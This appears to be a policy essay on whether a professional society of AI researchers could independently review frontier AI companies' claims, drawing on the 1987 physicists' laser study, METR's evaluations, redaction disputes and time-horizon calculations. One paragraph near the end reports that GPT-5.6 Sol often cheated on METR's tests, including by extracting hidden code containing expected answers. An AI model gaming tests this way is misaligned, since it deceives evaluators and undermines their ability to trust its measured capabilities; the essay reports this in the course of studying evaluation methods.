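In 2023 Britain created a government institute to test advanced AI, now called the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Department of Commerce. Companies give models to both voluntarily. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had supplied the two institutes and private evaluators with early versions of its o3 model, and that it reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". The British institute also publishes its own evaluations. An order President Trump issued in June 2026 set up another voluntary scheme for the government to examine models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

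Six companies signed the one-page accord at the White House on 29 September. They promised internal controls, a team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the audits and see that problems are fixed. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) noted that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and that some commentators questioned how strict or clear the controls were.

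At a later meeting with officials, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first compliance review by a board committee by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. OpenAI says that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But auditing a control is narrower than checking a claim, because an auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring software works as designed without asking whether its newest model is as capable, or as safe, as the company has told the public. The auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four promises in Baker Botts' summary requires anyone to publish the audit.

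The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, has stronger powers. Its investigation of several AI companies is expected to compel testimony and documents, but it concerns possible consumer harm, and a legal case is a slow way to check a technical claim.

Two international bodies summarize research for governments. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and first published in January 2025, draws on about 100 experts. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members are to report every year. Both rely mainly on existing research. They can point out that a claim has little support, but neither has a right to see the company records that would show whether it is true.

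### What the field's societies have published

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, published a report on the future of AI research by a panel led by Francesca Rossi of IBM. It covered 17 topics and included a survey with 475 respondents. About 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence. Three-quarters agreed that a lack of rigor in evaluating AI systems was holding back research.

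This is useful evidence about what researchers thought, but the respondents were a small part of the field and answered 18 months before GPT-6 Astra. Unlike the 1987 study group, the AAAI panel did not assess any particular system or have special access to one.

The policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists, issued principles for generative AI in June 2023. They cover matters such as ownership, personal data, the correction of errors and limits on deployment. The IEEE, a society of engineers, published a long guide to the ethical design of autonomous systems in 2019 and has since written technical standards. One standard, from 2021, defines levels of transparency that an assessor can test. A standard like this could help an auditor, but somebody would still have to apply it to a particular system and publish the result.

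AI researchers publish mostly at conferences, which review papers much as journals do. The largest, NeurIPS, began asking authors in 2020 to discuss the wider effects of their work, later replaced this with a checklist, and in 2021 opened a section for papers on datasets and tests. But conferences review only what people submit, and companies publish system cards on their own websites without submitting them to referees. NeurIPS already had more than 21,000 papers to review in 2025.

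In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition, which was enough for a gold medal. The competition's graders marked DeepMind's answers and confirmed the score of 35 out of 42. OpenAI had three former medalists grade its model's answers. Gregor Dolinar, the competition's president, said that a correct proof is valid whether a student or a machine wrote it, but that his organization could not validate the methods, including how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped.

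## Could a field-wide society review claims about frontier AI?

Most people who want outside checks on AI companies have proposed auditors. No society of AI researchers appears to have proposed a study like the physicists' 1980s study. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argued in *Frontier AI Auditing* for independent auditors with access to non-public information about safety and security at the leading companies. In Congress, members of both parties support the FRONTIER Act, which would license "independent verification organizations" to judge whether a company's safety measures keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. An article in Fortune (2026) compared these organizations to financial auditors, since public companies don't audit their own accounts. The think tank Third Way wants a mandatory review before release, by either one of them or the government's Center for AI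 Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The idea closest to a society review would use NeurIPS, the large AI conference. Developers would list their safety claims and state the scope of each, a network of reviewers would examine some of the claims more closely, and developers who didn't cooperate would face gradually stronger sanctions.

Unlike an auditor, who checks whether a company does what it promised, the 1987 study group had to settle a question that divided physicists. AI researchers now have a similar question about what caused the recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR concluded in November that AI was probably responsible for most of it. According to the technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. METR was confident that Anthropic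 had not simply begun to scale up its training computing faster, but other kinds of spending could still be part of the explanation. Nobody outside Anthropic has the data to say who is right.

### The case for a society

A society can choose what to study, whereas METR can study Anthropic only because Anthropic lets it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that critics doubt whether a nonprofit that relies on a company's cooperation can act as a check on it, and contrasted METR's position with the much stricter independence of bank examiners. A society would also need cooperation to see secret records, but it could publish a useful study without them. A company that refused to cooperate would have to explain itself to the profession it recruits from.

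A company may also cooperate because of a society's reputation. In 1983 the Pentagon welcomed a study by "a prestigious professional organization", according to Physics Today, and a company that wants investors or regulators to believe its claims has a similar reason to open its files to reviewers.

The best reason to have a society review these claims is that its members disagree. METR has about 30 staff and depends mainly on private philanthropy, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* It also belongs to a small circle of organizations that worry mostly about catastrophic risks. This doesn't make its numbers wrong, but someone who thinks the risks are exaggerated can easily ignore them. A report signed both by people who share Naam's doubts and by people who share METR's worries would be harder to ignore. The 1987 report was harder to ignore partly because people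 who had worked on military lasers signed it.

### The case against

In the 1980s, the government held nearly all the secrets about directed-energy weapons. Its security clearances let a Harvard professor and a weapons engineer read the same file, with legal penalties if either disclosed its contents. Several competing companies hold the secrets of frontier AI and keep them from one another. Anthropic would probably not let an OpenAI researcher examine its methods, even though she might be one of the few people able to judge them.

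The companies have a safety reason for secrecy as well as a commercial one. If the details Anthropic redacted would help other developers go faster, as Sam McCandlish said, a more open review would increase the risks that worry METR.

The physics of lasers was also public, and any physicist could check the equations used in most of the 1987 group's calculations. The most important claims about AI, however, concern what happens inside a company. A society of AI researchers would have much the same problem as the computer scientists of the 1980s, who had no accepted equations for judging missile defense software.

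This argument is strong against copying the 1987 study, but weaker against a study that uses what companies already publish. OpenAI and Google have both released data on how well AI does their own staff's work, and Naam thinks these data are more revealing than the famous benchmarks.

### The case for leaving it to existing evaluators

Testing models is a specialized job that METR's staff do full time, and they catch things a committee of professors might miss. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion on the evidence given, but that later evidence supported the conclusion. It published both its original review and an updated one, so readers could see what had changed.

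Governments could do more of this work themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework that would rely on new private assessors and noted that, with only about five frontier companies, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. But it warned that CAISI would need enough staff to keep up with every release. Third Way considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic assessment.

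Evaluators are better at testing frontier models than a professional society would be, so a society would waste its time building rival tests. It could do more good by judging whether the evaluators' evidence supports what companies and forecasters claim, and by getting people outside the evaluators' circle to agree on the answer.

### Access without a veto

Companies have given METR very different terms for publishing its work. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, but METR signed off on the final text (METR, 2026). METR's staff embedded at Anthropic need no prior approval to publish.

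A company's communications office is the wrong reviewer for a draft because it protects the company's reputation, whereas classification officers are supposed to protect secrets. An evaluator who knows the office will read the draft may soften it without being asked.

Redactions can also be hard for readers to assess. METR noted that some cuts to its November study were difficult to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. According to passages quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic had also declined in a few cases to give METR information it considered too sensitive.

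The physicists had some leverage in 1987 because they could refuse to publish the government's cut version. The same threat from a society would work only on a company that wanted the report published, since one that disliked the findings would be happy for a dispute over redactions to block it. The society would therefore need the right to publish its main conclusions whatever happened to the evidence, a right METR had in November. Congress could go further and subpoena a company, which no society can do, and Mowshowitz backed a suggestion that it do so with Anthropic.

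### Experts without a financial stake

The 1987 group included people from weapons laboratories, who knew the subject and had professional reasons to avoid an unfavorable report. Employees of AI companies often have a more direct interest in the outcome because they may own shares. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so anyone in the field can now own part of the company.

People can also have connections to a company without owning any of it. METR assesses OpenAI, and Mother Jones pointed out that Ajeya Cotra of METR is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. Nobody has shown that the marriage affected any finding, but a society would have to disclose a connection like this.

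Funding is the easier problem to solve. An article in Tech Policy Press proposed that frontier companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments, so that no assessor would depend on the company it was assessing. A society could also ask foundations for money, as the physicists did.

There are probably enough experts for a small review. METR's study of acceleration took about 27 weeks of one person's work. Fifteen society members who each gave one day a week for six months would contribute

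15 × 26 / 5 = 78 weeks.

But the members would need time to learn how a company works. METR, even with full-time staff, said its view of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Financial interests are also easier to check than prior opinions. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, which weakens the objection that METR found it because its staff already worried about it. A finding that surprises the researchers deserves more trust than one they hoped for. A society could record its members' expectations by asking each of them to write down a forecast before seeing the data.

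### Speed

The 1987 group released its report 26 months after its first meeting. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had released Astra 6.2 by late November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. Any report on a particular model would be out of date long before a society finished it.

A society could instead review a claim about the whole field, as the physicists did when they examined types of laser. But this works only if the gap is large. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, then 26 months allows 6.5 doublings, and

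2^6.5 ≈ 90.

Research could therefore close a gap smaller than a factor of 90 before the report appeared. The physicists could work slowly because most of their gaps were larger and lasers were improving much more slowly than AI is today. A six-month study would span only one and a half doublings, a factor of about three, which reviewers could reasonably account for in their conclusions.

Evaluators who work within a company's release schedule have little time. METR had ten business days of access for its tests of Opus 5.5 and called the evaluation preliminary. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input*, by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), noted that the demand for timely work made the UN panel's mandate quite different from that of most scientific panels. A society review would also need to move faster than scientists are used to, but it could take much longer than an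 evaluation tied to a model release.

### Staying technical

People read the physicists' report politically, and the reaction to METR's November study has been more dramatic. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, shortened its timelines, while Mowshowitz worried in *Quickly, There's No Time* that some people were overreacting. Christiano, speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones called this view an outlier.

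METR estimated how fast test scores were rising. Predicting a disaster from that estimate requires further assumptions, such as that the models would be dangerous and that nobody would stop them. METR separated its "subjective conclusions about risk" from its empirical findings. A society should publish only empirical findings and leave subjective conclusions to its individual members.

Getting members to agree is another difficulty. The 1987 study group signed every conclusion together, including a timeline that at least one member disliked. Brundage and colleagues instead told readers that being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim, which makes it easier to recruit people but harder to know who believes what. A society could print a vote beside each conclusion, which would have shown what Avizonis thought of the 1987 timeline of "a decade or more".

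### A gap worked through

The 1987 group's way of measuring gaps also works for the claim that AI will soon do month-long research projects on its own. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI does software tasks that take people months.

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. METR measures AI by its "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given rate of success, where the length is the time a skilled person would need. Its chart gives Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, a horizon of 4 hours at 80 percent success, according to Naam. METR had put the figure at 3.1 hours in May, but this barely affects the result. The gap is

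167 / 4 ≈ 42, or about 5.4 doublings.

At one doubling every four months, that takes about 22 months. The table repeats the calculation for three other figures from Naam.

| Measure, at 80 percent success | Horizon | Gap to 167 hours | Time to close it at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview | 4 hours | 42 | 22 months |
| METR's tests, estimated for OpenAI's models from their general test scores | About 9 hours | 19 | 17 months |
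| OpenAI's own research tasks, as adjusted by Naam | 16 minutes | 630 | 37 months |
| Google's own tasks | 9 minutes | 1,100 | 40 months |

The first two rows start at different dates, but both reach 167 hours in early 2028. The last two reach it around the end of 2029. Naam thinks even the later date is too soon, because OpenAI's horizon at 80 percent grew far more slowly between June and October than in the forecasts.

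His conclusion depends on the required success rate. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that between March and October, its agents' success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. It helps to turn these rates into odds, the number of successes for each failure:

| Task length | March | October |
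|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 0.23 / 0.77 = 0.30 | 0.46 / 0.54 = 0.85 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 0.13 / 0.87 = 0.15 | 0.35 / 0.65 = 0.54 |

In March the odds of success halved when a task became twice as long, but in October they fell by only a little over a third. If this pattern also holds for shorter and longer tasks, which is a crude assumption, it gives a horizon for any success rate.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Time to double | Time from October to reach 167 hours |
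|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months | About 2.5 years |
| 80 percent | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | About 14 years |

Estimates based on the same company's data put agents that can complete month-long projects either two and a half or fourteen years away. OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks but only slightly more reliable on short ones. Some failures on short tasks may have little to do with the models, since researchers sometimes make ambiguous or impossible requests and the agents' tools can break. Naam adjusted for such failures, but nobody knows exactly how much to adjust.

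### Which measure is right?

The right success rate depends on whether somebody can spot a failure. Suppose that a month-long project consists of 20 one-day steps, and that AI succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time. If nobody notices mistakes, the whole project succeeds only

0.8²⁰ ≈ 1 percent

of the time. If a program or a person catches every mistake at once, the AI can try again, and the project takes about 25 percent longer. Even a 50 percent success rate would then be useful.

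Much research has no such check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November update to its tests, which added tasks that require judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A review could not put a number on the gap for a task like designing an evaluation, just as the physicists could give no number for the X-ray laser.

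Even automatically scored tests are open to dispute. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objected that METR's tasks were unrealistic and that it had timed too few people from too narrow a group. METR itself thinks a specialist could finish some tasks up to ten times faster than the people it timed. At four months per doubling, a tenfold difference equals about 13 months of progress.

The uncertainty in a single measurement can be just as large. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 50 percent success ranged from 5 to 66 hours, a gap equal to about 15 months of progress. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating, which included extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

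METR has also tried a measure based on cost, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It compares how much a person and an AI would each have to spend to get the same improvement, and finds the budget at which they are equally good value. Below that budget, the AI is cheaper. In a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, the best of six models broke even at $3,300. A month of human work at METR's assumed $150 an hour costs about $25,000, only about eight times as much. But the models were older, the test covered one narrow problem, and several of the other models made no real progress.

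As with the excimer laser in 1987, people can agree on the data but reach very different answers because they have different tasks in mind. For well-specified software tasks with reliable checks, "soon" is defensible, and early 2028 is a reasonable estimate. For ordinary research without close supervision, the evidence suggests a later date, though the 14 years shouldn't be taken literally. If AI is speeding up its own development, it could improve much faster than OpenAI measured between March and October.

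### Terms for a workable review

1. The society picks a question that will still matter when the current models are gone, such as how far AI is from doing month-long research, and asks it about several companies at once.

2. The members choose the tasks, the success rates and the rules for counting cheating before they see any results, and they report at least two success rates. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, which offers a framework for testing capability claims, could be a starting point.

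3. Each company signs a list of the records and staff that the reviewers will see. It can remove only specified kinds of information, its communications office has no part in the decision, and it must finish within 30 days. The society can always publish its main conclusions, say what it asked for and didn't get, and say which conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see.

4. Members hold no shares in any frontier developer and don't work for one. Company researchers can give evidence and answer questions. The group includes both optimists and skeptics about the pace of AI, along with someone from an evaluator such as METR, and it publishes every member's connections.

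5. Foundations or a common fund pay for the work, and no company can withdraw money because it dislikes a finding.

6. Each company gets two weeks to point out factual errors, and the society prints its reply with the report. Two people outside the group redo the calculations and compare every number in the summary with the chapters. This would have caught the physicists' wrong figure for chemical lasers.

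7. The group finishes in six months and updates its numbers every year.

8. The report gives no advice on policy. If the society's council wants to give some, it waits at least six months and publishes it separately.

The third term will be the hardest to get. Anthropic has accepted something close to it for METR's six embedded staff, who use company laptops. A society would be asking for it for fifteen part-time reviewers from different universities, who are harder to supervise.

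A society should probably start with public information, as the American Physical Society did in its 2003 study of boost-phase missile defense. OpenAI and Google have already published enough to compare their figures with METR's, and OpenAI says governments should require every lab to track and report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. A first report could show which missing records would change its conclusions, and the society could then ask each company for those records.
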